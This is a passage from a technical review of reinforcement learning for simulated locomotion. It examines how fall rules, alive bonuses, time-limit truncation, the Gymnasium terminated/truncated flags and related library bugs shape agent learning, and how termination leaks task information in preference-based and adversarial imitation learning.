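Sun and colleagues credit the smaller set of states that the agent has to learn about. They support this with a result for simple tasks that have a finite number of states and no randomness, and in which an agent that enters a forbidden state can never return. In the worst case, the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to the number of states. Ending the episode at the first violation reduces that loss by a factor of at least

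N/(N − F + 1)

where N is the number of states and F is the number of forbidden ones. If 900 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is 1,000/101, or about 10. A simulated humanoid has a continuous range of states, and it may be able to get up again, so the formula illustrates the argument without predicting the size of the effect.

The fall rule also prevents some ways of moving, which could explain part of the result. Without the rule, a body that slides or rolls along the ground earns the same forward reward as one that walks at the same speed. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* ends an episode if the simulated rat's trunk or upper limbs touch the ground or its body tilts more than 45°, partly to prevent prone and rolling movement. The experiment by Sun and colleagues can't separate the effect of useless data collected on the ground from the effect of rewards earned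 there.

Differences in reward and starting pose help explain why the humanoid in *DeepMimic* learned to walk without a fall rule while the one trained by Sun and colleagues didn't. *DeepMimic*'s imitation reward described an entire walking posture, and many of its episodes began in mid-stride. A reward for speed alone provides far less incentive to get up after a fall, and episodes in these benchmarks always begin in nearly the same pose.

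Designers can use this property of termination deliberately. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the episode ends if the robot's foot on the board moves more than 5 cm from where it started. This is the main cause of termination early in training, and the robot has to learn to plant its foot before it can collect much reward for moving the board. Later, episodes more often end because the board has gone out of bounds. The paper calls this an implicit curriculum, since the robot learns the skills in order although the rules never change. That is plausible, but the shift alone doesn't prove that the 5 cm rule helped, because any robot that gets better at keeping its foot still would show the same shift.

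### Why the two experiments without a bonus disagree

Sun and colleagues got agents to walk without an alive bonus, and Reda and colleagues did not. The rewards offer a better explanation for this difference than the choice of algorithm, which explains little. Both groups used TD3, and Sun and colleagues succeeded even with the standard version, which has no recurrent network. The implementations differed in details such as the number of samples per update (256 against 100). The simulated bodies also differed, but nobody has measured how much that matters here.

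In Gymnasium, the MuJoCo walker's only penalty is for control effort, and it comes to 0.006 per step with all six joints at full torque. PyBullet's reward penalizes control effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits, and early attempts at walking incur all three penalties. If these penalties exceed the small forward reward that the walker earns early in training, each extra step it stays upright lowers its return, even though competent walking would earn a high reward. An alive bonus of 1 can offset these penalties until the gait improves.

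Sun and colleagues also didn't remove every reward for staying up. Their list of settings includes a one-off reward of −1 when an episode ends early, for all tasks except the mazes. At γ = 0.99 this fall penalty ranks policies in the same way as an alive bonus of 0.01 per step. That is tiny, but so are the costs:

- In Walker2d, wasting full torque on the spot forever has a discounted cost of 0.006/0.01 = 0.6. This is less than the penalty of 1, so wasted effort alone can never make falling worthwhile.
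- In Hopper, which has three joints, the same calculation gives 0.3.
- In Humanoid, random torques cost about 0.09 per step, or 9 in total, which is far more than the penalty of 1. There the forward reward has to make up the difference, and a forward speed of about 0.07 m/s is enough to do so.

A small penalty for falling therefore seems to be enough when the other penalties are also small, at least if the fall rule is in place. The experiment doesn't show that agents can do without such an incentive, or that the result holds for tasks where the other penalties are larger. Sun and colleagues also found that larger penalties for early termination made agents more cautious in their navigation tasks, with fewer violations and less reward.

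This explanation rests on comparing two papers that differ in several ways. A better test would be to run PyBullet's Walker2D with no bonus and scale its penalties down step by step. If the explanation is right, walking should appear once the penalties are small enough. A second test would be to repeat the MuJoCo runs without the reward of −1. Neither paper tests bonuses between 0 and 1, although the calculations above suggest that a value far below 1 may be enough in MuJoCo.

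### Fall rules that end an episode only sometimes

Filtering out data from the ground keeps an agent from learning to recover from a fall, because it never sees what happens after one. Sun and colleagues noticed a related problem in a navigation task, where frequent terminations confined the agent to a small region around its starting point. Robots have to cope with falls, so more recent work has tried rules that let some episodes continue.

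*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow recorded movements and to recover when it lost its balance. While the robot's height differs from the recording by more than 0.25 m or its orientation by more than 90°, each step ends the episode with probability p = 0.005. This gives the robot an average of 200 steps, or 4 seconds, to recover.

The probability works like extra discounting. If the robot stays out of bounds and earns a constant reward r per step, its expected discounted return is

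r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

This is 100r when p = 0 and γ = 0.99, and r when p = 1, which is an ordinary fall rule. The table shows the multiple of r for each value of p that Yang and colleagues tried, assuming γ = 0.99, along with two of the errors they measured.

| Chance of ending per step out of bounds | Value of staying out of bounds | Average body-position error | Average joint-angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
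| 0 | 100r | 56.3 mm | 0.0985 rad |
| 0.005 | 67r | 48.9 mm | 0.1174 rad |
| 0.01 | 50r | 50.7 mm | 0.1150 rad |
| 0.05 | 17r | 52.5 mm | 0.1166 rad |

With no chance of termination, the robot had the largest position error but the smallest joint-angle error. From watching the simulations, Yang and colleagues suggest that it kept to simple, stable motions instead of following difficult parts of the recording. Their limits also count a robot as out of bounds if it stays on its feet while the recording goes down to the floor. Without termination, it can stay standing and collect partial rewards until the recording gets easier.

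They also pushed the trained robots hard enough to change their speed by 5 m/s, 40 times each, during a dance recording. With p = 0.005, the robot got back to within 0.25 m of the recorded movement every time. Without the termination rule, it did so in 62.5% of the trials. With a stricter limit of 0.15 m, the recovery rates were 90% and 55%, respectively. The robot that trained without the rule could spend the most time in fallen states, yet it recovered least often. Practice on the ground was evidently not enough, and the difference probably comes at least partly from the incentive. But the rule also added more fresh starts to the data, so the comparison doesn't establish that the incentive was responsible.

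A third version ended the episode after exactly 200 consecutive steps out of bounds. With this rule, the robot recovered in 97.5% of trials under both limits, but it sometimes stood still until the recording had moved past a hard passage and then rejoined the recording. A fixed grace period leaves time for this, whereas a small risk of termination at every step discourages waiting from the start.

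The recovery test covers only one recording, and the spread in the published plots comes from different moments within a training run, not from repeated runs. With 40 trials, 100% and 97.5% differ by a single trial. The comparison of probabilities leaves out p = 1, the ordinary rule, so it suggests that some risk of termination is better than none for this task, but not that a soft rule beats the ordinary one.

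### Choosing the incentive separately

An ordinary fall penalty works only if it is larger than the loss the agent expects from continuing. In *AGILE*, a training toolkit for humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) point out that this must hold in every state from which the robot could fall. The expected return also changes during training, so a penalty that works at one stage can fail at another.

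Their alternative keeps the episode ending but changes the training target. For a bad ending such as a fall, the target is

r + γV(s) − σ

where V(s) is the value estimate for the final state and σ is 5. The term γV(s) makes the ending neutral, as if the episode had continued, and subtracting σ then makes it worse than continuing, whether the expected return is positive or negative. The toolkit first rescales all rewards to a standard size, so the same σ can serve for every task.

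An offset of 5 can lower a value estimate by 500. Suppose the agent always ends the episode in state s, and the value estimate V for s trains on this target. The estimate settles where V = r − 5 + 0.99V, so V = (r − 5)/0.01, compared with r/0.01 without the offset. Gymnasium's Humanoid has a hidden fall penalty of the same size, although its rewards are on a different scale.

Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with a hand-tuned penalty on a task in which a Booster T1 robot has to stand up from the ground. With the rule, more episodes reached the time limit without a bad ending over five random seeds, and the results varied much less from seed to seed. They warn that the target depends on the network's own value estimates, so errors in those estimates can feed back into training.

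Zhao and colleagues still advise ending every episode in which the robot can't recover, to avoid using computation on hopeless data. Their formula lets this filter be chosen separately from the incentive. Setting σ to zero for falls would keep the filter and remove the incentive, which is one of the two tests missing from the earlier work. But they use zero only for neutral endings such as time limits, and their published comparison is between a σ of 5 and a tuned penalty. It is therefore still unknown how well a robot would learn with the filter alone.

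## Experiments on time limits

Unlike a fall, a time limit ends the episode regardless of what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues pointed out that researchers use time limits for two purposes, each of which needs its own training target.

In a time-limited task, the limit is part of the task. A hopper that has 2.4 seconds to get as far as possible should use all of that time, and its state afterwards doesn't matter. In a time-unlimited task, the hopper should keep going indefinitely, and the researcher interrupts it during training only so that the data include many fresh starts.

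### A training target for each kind of task

For a time-limited task, Pardo and colleagues train the value estimate on these targets:

- r, if the agent falls or the time runs out
- r + γV(s′, k) otherwise, where k is the number of steps left

The value estimate must account for the number of steps remaining, k, because the same posture is worth much more with 500 steps left than with one. An agent that observes the remaining time is called time-aware. In the experiments, the time-aware agent's observation included a number that fell from 1 to 0 over the episode.

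For a time-unlimited task, the targets are:

- r, if the agent falls
- r + γV(s′) otherwise, including on the last step before the time limit

A common mistake is to use r alone as the target at the time limit when the agent can't observe how much time is left. The same posture then gets a target of r in one episode and r + γV(s′) in another, and the value estimate settles between the two.

Pardo and colleagues showed on a small grid that the combination can be wrong for both kinds of task. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gave 20, each move gave −1, and an episode lasted three steps. The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three steps. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the corner worth 50, which is the best policy without a limit. The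 agent with the mistaken target always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it.

### The Last Moment problem

The simplest of their examples has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there costs 1. With three steps per episode, the possible outcomes are:

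| Jump on step | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0, +1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, +1 | +1 |
| Never | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A time-aware agent can learn to wait and jump on the last step. To an agent without a clock, state A looks the same on every step, so a fixed rule makes it jump either immediately or never. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best policy is to stay in A and earn 0. (In a two-step episode, jumping at random with a probability of one half would earn 0.25 on average. With three or more steps, staying is best even if the agent can randomize.)

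If the task has no time limit, jumping is always a bad choice, because at γ = 0.99 the reward of 1 leads to later penalties with a discounted total of −99. Whether jumping at the last moment is a good choice therefore depends on whether the researcher intended the task to have a time limit.

The remaining time can also affect how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars must reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the driver forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of causing a crash. The time-aware agent adjusted its choice to the time and distance left. Five agents without access to the remaining time could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position. A walker choosing between a slow, steady gait and a fast, unsteady one faces a similar decision.

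### Hopping with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on Gym's Hopper with episodes of 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds of simulated time. They compared agents with and without the remaining time in their observations, using the same 40 random seeds for both.

At γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock did about equally well at first, but then those without one levelled off. This is probably because a poor hopper falls before the time limit, so the conflicting targets matter only once the agents improve enough to reach the limit often.

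The time-aware agents learned to lunge forward just before the time limit. Hopper's forward reward is its speed at each step, and a step lasts 0.008 seconds, so every metre travelled is worth 125 points. A lunge that gains 20 cm adds 25 points. The lunge would generally have led to a fall if the simulation had continued, so it is the right behaviour for a 2.4-second task but not if the hopper is meant to keep going.

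At γ = 1, the agents that could not observe the time did far worse. They consistently learned to stay in place, which still earned them the alive bonus. Pardo and colleagues suggest that the conflicts between targets are larger without discounting. For an agent that earns 1 per step, the remaining return falls from 300 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end, compared with a fall from 95 to 1 at γ = 0.99.

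The time-aware agents moved forward with the same reward and discount factor. An agent can hop steadily without knowing how much time remains, so the reward favoured moving forward even for the hopper that stood still, which had failed to learn the better policy. Someone who saw only the motionless hopper might have blamed the alive bonus and lowered it, but the problem was how the algorithm handled the time limit.

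Giving agents the remaining time as an input also improved performance on two other MuJoCo tasks: Reacher, in which an arm has 50 steps to reach a target, and InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps. In InvertedPendulum, the time-aware agents' value estimates fell correctly as time ran out, while the other agents learned a constant value. An agent gains nothing there by lunging at the last moment, so the improvement presumably came from the better estimates.

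### How a target of 3 can replace a value of 300

Suppose a walker earns a reward of 3 per step, never falls and has a discount factor of 0.99. If its task has no time limit, its value is 3/0.01 = 300. The target on an ordinary step is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, which matches that value. If the algorithm treats truncation as termination, the target on the last step before the time limit is 3.

Only one step per episode has the wrong target, but bootstrapping spreads the error to the others. Suppose the walker's posture gives no clue to the time, so that any step has a 1/T chance of being the last one before a limit of T steps. With one-step targets, the estimate then settles at

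V = 3/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

This is the same formula as for the soft fall rule in *Stubborn*, so the walker learns as though every step had a 1/T chance of termination.

| Time limit | Estimate at γ = 0.99 (correct value: 300) | Estimate at γ = 0.999 (correct value: 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 273 | 1,501 |
| 300 steps | 226 | 693 |
| 200 steps | 201 | 500 |

With the standard limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the estimate is 9% too low. A shorter limit or a higher discount factor makes the error much larger.

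The mistake also makes the algorithm underestimate the penalty for falling. Hopper's alive bonus of 1 is equivalent to a fall penalty of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the algorithm treats a 200-step limit as termination, it estimates the bonuses lost in a fall at only 67. In a task with mostly negative rewards, the mistake makes value estimates too high. For example, an agent that receives −0.5 per step has a true value of −50, but its target at the cut-off is −0.5.

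The rare bad targets can also dominate the training error, because algorithms usually minimize the squared difference between estimate and target. If the walker's estimate is 300, a target of 3 gives a squared error of 88,209. Averaged over 1,000 steps, that is about 88 per step, the same as if every estimate were off by 9.4. Longer training can't remove this error, because nothing in the network's input identifies the last step.

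Pardo and colleagues list several reasons agents that aren't given the time often do well anyway. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, the discount factor may be low, or something in the observation, such as the distance travelled, may reveal the time. Errors in the value estimates may also leave the ranking of actions unchanged. For example, if every estimate is 9% too low, the best action still has the highest estimate.

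### Training on short episodes for a long run

For time-unlimited tasks, the remedy is to bootstrap at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues tested this by training hoppers on episodes of at most 200 steps (1.6 seconds) and then letting them run for up to a million steps (more than two hours). With ordinary PPO, the best run from any of the 40 seeds lasted 7,238 steps, just under a minute. With bootstrapping at the limit, agents completed the full million steps seven times.

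An agent can learn from such short episodes because hopping is repetitive. The posture in which one episode is cut off also occurs in the middle of others, where the agent observes what comes next. The method depends on reliable value estimates for the states where episodes are cut off, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. Seven completed runs are enough to show that the method can produce a hopper with great endurance, but not that it usually does.

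They found a similar benefit in a task with no fall rule and no alive bonus, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. After training on 50-step episodes, the best agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached 36 targets in a 1,000-step test, compared with 21 for the best agent that did not.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison using TD3 and PyBullet, with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at the limit improved results significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than the other bodies. HalfCheetah is the control case for the alive bonus and the fall rule, but it is one of the tasks most exposed to the error of not bootstrapping at the limit, because all its episodes end there.

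In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at the time limit raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough terrain and greatly reduced the error of the value estimates, although the robots could also learn without it.

*Tonic* (2020), a later software library by Pardo, includes another comparison using PPO. Treating time limits as interruptions worked best. When the algorithm treated them as terminations, the agent needed the time in its observations, as expected from the two sets of targets.

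Another option is to let the simulation run past the limit and count the rewards that follow. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how long the extension has to be. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, then n extra steps leave out a discounted total of at most

r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ)

For the walker with a reward of 3 per step, 459 extra steps bring the error below 3, or 1% of the value. Running these steps avoids relying on a value estimate that may be wrong, but it takes more computation. They add 46% to a 1,000-step episode and more than triple the length of a 200-step one. At γ = 0.999, an error of 1% would require about 4,600 extra steps.

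### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

For years, Gym used a single "done" flag for both falls and time limits, which made them easy to confuse. An entry in a separate dictionary of extra information identified time limits, but many programmers didn't know about it. They multiplied the value of the next state by (1 − done), which set it to zero at a time limit as well as after a fall.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains the later change, attributes incorrect handling of time limits to missing documentation. In July 2022, its developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known algorithm that learns the values of actions). Only one, from Google's TensorFlow Agents library, handled time limits correctly. That library returned a discount factor instead of "done", with zero marking a true ending. The Farama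 Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* describe a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations as incorrect but give no count.

Gym 0.25 introduced two separate flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and version 0.26 made them standard. The corrected code multiplies the next state's value by (1 − terminated), so only a true ending sets that value to zero. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the current library, shows the old and corrected formulas and labels the old one incorrect.

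The developers deliberately made the change incompatible with old programs. They had considered keeping "done" and hiding the additional information inside it, but faulty programs would then have kept running without an error message, and nobody would have had a reason to fix them. The two new flags make the correct target easy to write, but a programmer can still combine them in one line, "done = terminated or truncated", and keep using the old formula.

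The environment's designer also has to choose the right flag. If the time limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation counts reaching it as termination and asks designers to include the remaining time in the observation. Gymnasium has a wrapper, an add-on around the environment, that supplies the time. The tutorial gives a robot going out of bounds as a possible case of truncation. A walker with a value of 300 loses all of it by crossing the boundary if the crossing counts as termination, but loses nothing if it counts as truncation and the algorithm bootstraps.

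### How training libraries handle time limits now

By 2026, bootstrapping at time limits had become normal for off-policy algorithms such as TD3, which reuse stored experience. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of algorithms, has done it for off-policy methods since July 2021. The library also did it for PPO by January 2022, when its companion library SB3-Contrib updated its own PPO variant to match.

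Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* records no change to this handling between August 2023 and the June 2026 release. The project had also been adding the time to the observations in some robot-arm tasks, but dropped this once its replay buffer could handle time limits. According to SLM-Lab's *Changelog*, the algorithms in version 4 had to infer what "done" meant, which led to subtle bugs, and version 5 uses both flags.

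CleanRL, a library of short, readable implementations, kept the old behaviour in PPO. Josh00-Lu (2024) proposed a correction in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*. Two users replied that CleanRL had done much worse than Stable-Baselines3 on their own tasks, one of which was flying a quadrotor, and that the correction closed the gap. A contributor who had tried a similar change saw only limited gains on the default MuJoCo tasks. The maintainer answered that a comprehensive evaluation had shown no apparent effect, that the existing code followed the original algorithm, and that the correction required extra computation.

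These reports are hard to reconcile with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail. The differences among the reports themselves are easier to explain. On the default MuJoCo tasks, with 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate in the worked example is only 9% too low, and agents that fall early never reach the limit. Making the distinction can help more on tasks with shorter limits or no falls. Josh00-Lu noticed the largest differences in tasks like Swimmer, where episodes end by truncation far more often than by termination.

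A comparison on Atari games also suggests that the effect is often small. In *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, hexonfox (2024) ran three implementations of PPO five times on each of 56 games. Scores differed significantly in nine games, and an unrelated limit on episode length explained three of those. A contributor named the handling of truncation as one known difference between CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but nobody tested whether it caused the differences in the other six games.

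A library that has both flags can still contain an error. In *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation*, MatthewCWeston (January 2026) reported that the PPO code in RLlib, a library for large-scale training, marked every episode as terminated, including those it had cut off. A project member checked this with an environment that counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step. The state 5 had a value target of 4.90 in a complete episode, but 1.00 in an episode cut off right after that step.

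The episode in that test was cut off because the program had collected the 16 steps it needed for a batch of training data, not because of a time limit. Such a fault can affect the end of every batch, even if the agent never reaches the time limit. One user wrote that the bug seemed to affect performance greatly and that collecting only complete episodes helped. On 20 January, the developers were still discussing which part of the code was at fault.

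Parallel simulation can cause another error. To save time, training programs often run many copies of an environment and restart each copy automatically when its episode ends. As gxm's *Design Decisions* explains, the observation returned after the last step may then belong to the next episode. An algorithm can read the truncation flag correctly and still bootstrap from the wrong state. If a walker's state in mid-stride has a value of 300 and its starting pose 280, the target is wrong by about 20, which is much harder to notice than an error of 297.

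Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways in which Gymnasium now handles restarts:

- **Same-step mode** restarts the environment immediately and stores the true final observation in a separate place. The training code has to fetch it from there in order to bootstrap correctly. Gymnasium worked this way before version 1.0.
- **Next-step mode**, the current default, returns the true final observation and uses the following step to restart. The code has to leave that following step out of the training data, or the agent will learn from a transition that joins the end of one episode to the start of another.
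- **Disabled mode** leaves the restart to the user, which keeps the code simple but can be slower.

Programmers have to write training code for a particular mode, because the number of steps per episode differs between modes. Code written for the old default can therefore bootstrap from the wrong data under the new default, even if it uses "terminated" and "truncated" correctly.

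## Experiments that replace the reward but keep the fall rule

A fall rule gives the agent information about the task. To measure how much, an experimenter can replace the original reward with an uninformative one, keep the fall rule, and score the trained agent on the original reward. If the agent still stays upright, it must have learned to do so from the way episodes end.

Most of the evidence comes from research on learning rewards from human judgements or demonstrations. The information the fall rule provides is a nuisance in this research, because an algorithm can seem to have learned what people want when it has only learned to make episodes long.

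### Termination as leaked information

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that never observed the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a neural network reward function to these choices and trained the agents to maximize that reward.

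"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removes the fall rule from Gym's robot tasks because termination conditions encode information about the task even when the agent can't observe the reward. Every episode runs to its full length, and the agent is penalized for leaving the permitted range instead. This penalty is part of the hidden reward, so the agent has to learn about it from comparisons between clips of its behavior. For the same reason, the paper hides lost lives and the ends of games from the agent in Atari.

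"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports no scores with the fall rule left on, so it is unknown how much the rule would have revealed about the true reward. Without the rule, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, a hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time. Gymnasium's default fall rule ends an episode when the hopper's torso tilts more than about 11°, which would cut off every backflip near its start.

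The result is also relevant to the experiment by Sun and colleagues, whose agents never learned to move forward without the fall rule. Those agents lost no reward by lying on the ground, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept a penalty for being out of range. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that an incentive to stay up can be enough, even if the training data include everything that happens after a fall.

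In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the end-of-episode signal as well as the task reward. Their agents received only a curiosity reward, equal to the error of a network that predicted what would happen next. They pointed out that in the Atari game Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score. Their curiosity reward was a squared error, which can't be negative, so it would also have acted as an alive bonus if they had kept the signal.

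Without the end-of-episode signal, the algorithm bootstrapped through every death as if it were an ordinary step back to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they could predict the familiar start well and returning there earned them little curiosity reward. Removing the signal therefore doesn't remove every incentive to survive if the environment still resets. In a version of Ant, curiosity alone produced what Burda and colleagues call walking-like behaviour. The evidence is a video, because an ant trained this way can walk in any direction, so distance along the track doesn't measure its progress.

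In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy and stops the episode when something goes wrong. One test set the reward for these interventions to zero but still counted each stop as a termination. Because a stop cut off all remaining rewards, the policy learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The paper's remedy is to count the stop as a truncation, so that it no longer acts as a penalty.

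### The constant that comparisons can't reveal

When episodes can differ in length, learning from clips has another problem, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, analysed. The usual method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips. If both clips have the same number of steps, a constant added to every reward raises both sums equally and cancels out.

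Suppose two 50-step clips of a hopper have total rewards of 22 and 20. The formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the first. Adding 1 to the reward at every step changes the totals to 72 and 70, and subtracting 1 changes them to −28 and −30, but the probability stays at 0.88. No number of such comparisons can therefore show which of the three rewards is right. This wouldn't matter if episodes had a fixed length. If a fall ends the episode, the original and increased rewards favour staying up, but the reduced reward gives the hopper about −0.6 per step, so falling immediately is better unless it can learn to move much better.

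The constant then depends on arbitrary details of the method, such as the network's starting weights or how the programmer rescales its output. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. This was harmless in their full-length episodes, but with a fall rule, an agent that expected below-average rewards would have scored higher by falling.

Knox and colleagues report that, in gridworlds whose episodes could end early, the problem made the usual method perform extremely badly with both synthetic and human preferences until they added a stopgap. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to the same length.

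One way to recover the constant c is to let clips continue into the absorbing state. If a hopper falls after 30 steps of a 50-step clip, the remaining 20 steps have zero reward. Adding c to the reward for each real step adds 30c to this clip and 50c to a clip without a fall, so the comparison depends on c. This method works only if people's choices reflect the steps lost after the fall.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tested the effect of including such steps in 30 random gridworlds, using three-step clips and noisy synthetic preferences. When the agent took the action with the highest learned score, including them helped significantly at every training set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. When the learned scores served as rewards for further training, the tests detected no difference.

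Knox and colleagues prefer to change the model of human choice so that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. A constant that makes falling the best decision also changes the regret of every clip that includes a fall, so the comparisons can rule it out. However, this model assumes that people can recognize good decisions.

### Rewards from a discriminator

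In adversarial imitation learning, the data are demonstrations by an expert, often an agent trained earlier on the true reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a given state and action came from the expert. The learner earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Three formulas are common (with natural logarithms):

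| D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +2.30 | −0.11 | +2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so they all favour imitation when episodes are of equal length, but they differ in sign. The first is always positive, so even clumsy behaviour earns more than the zero that follows a termination. Even excellent imitation earns less than zero under the second, which is always negative.

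A discriminator fixed at D = 0.5 carries no information about the expert. The first formula then gives a reward of about +0.69 per step whatever the agent does, and the second gives about −0.69. At γ = 0.99, the first is equivalent to a penalty of about 69 for ending the episode, and the second to a reward of about 69 for ending it.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects survival bias and termination bias. To show how strong survival bias can be, they imagine a perfect discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The agent is one step from its goal, where the episode would end. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns

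γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ exceeds 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50 times as much.

A real discriminator keeps learning, so it might eventually stop rewarding the loop. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which even the best possible discriminator gives a detour a higher return than the expert's route. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so it gets D = 1/2. The step to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step back gets D = 0 and no reward. With a reward of −log(1−D) and γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

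### What agents learn from a constant reward

Kostrikov and colleagues ran the test on Hopper with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, the always-positive reward and no demonstrations. The agent scored around 1,000 on the true reward, about a third of the expert's score. It outscored behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly, but the researchers had made copying harder by keeping only every 20th step of the demonstrations.

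The agent trained on a constant reward scored about 1,000, roughly what a hopper earns from the alive bonus by standing still for a whole episode. The constant reward gave the agent no reason to move forward, so it had probably learned only to balance. A table that listed its score as a third of expert performance would mislead readers about how much of the expert's hopping it had learned.

Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 in five gridworld tasks, where the agent must reach a goal or open a door. The table gives success rates, each measured over 60 test episodes (20 for each of three random seeds). The last two rows show proposed remedies.

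| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), trained | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, trained | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1−D), trained | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

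With the always-positive reward, agents kept going until the time limit and almost never finished, whether or not the discriminator was trained. With the constant −0.69, the results depended on what else could end the episode. In Empty, only reaching the goal does, so the fastest way to end the episode is to solve the task, and the agent did so without seeing a demonstration. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The agent succeeded 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from opening a door at random. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed, and the agent never succeeded.

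An agent can solve a gridworld task with a constant negative reward, and a hopper can learn to balance with a constant positive one. In both cases, the designer supplied the knowledge about the task by choosing what ends an episode.

### The same rewards with and without a fall rule

If the sign of the reward matters only because of the fall rule, it should make no difference in HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) includes this comparison, run with PPO, five demonstrations and five random seeds per task. Scores are scaled so that 1 is roughly expert level.

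| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| D | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| e^D | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

All five reward formulas reached expert level on HalfCheetah, which has no fall rule. On the three bodies with a fall rule, the same formulas ranged from complete success to complete failure. HalfCheetah's body also differs from the other three, but it is hard to see why that would make all five rewards work equally well.

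The last row shows that a positive reward isn't enough. The reward e^D lies between 1 and 2.72, so it equals an imitation reward of 0 to 1.72 plus an alive bonus of 1. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 to behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's damages early learning. The PyBullet walker similarly balanced and never took a step when its alive bonus was 5.

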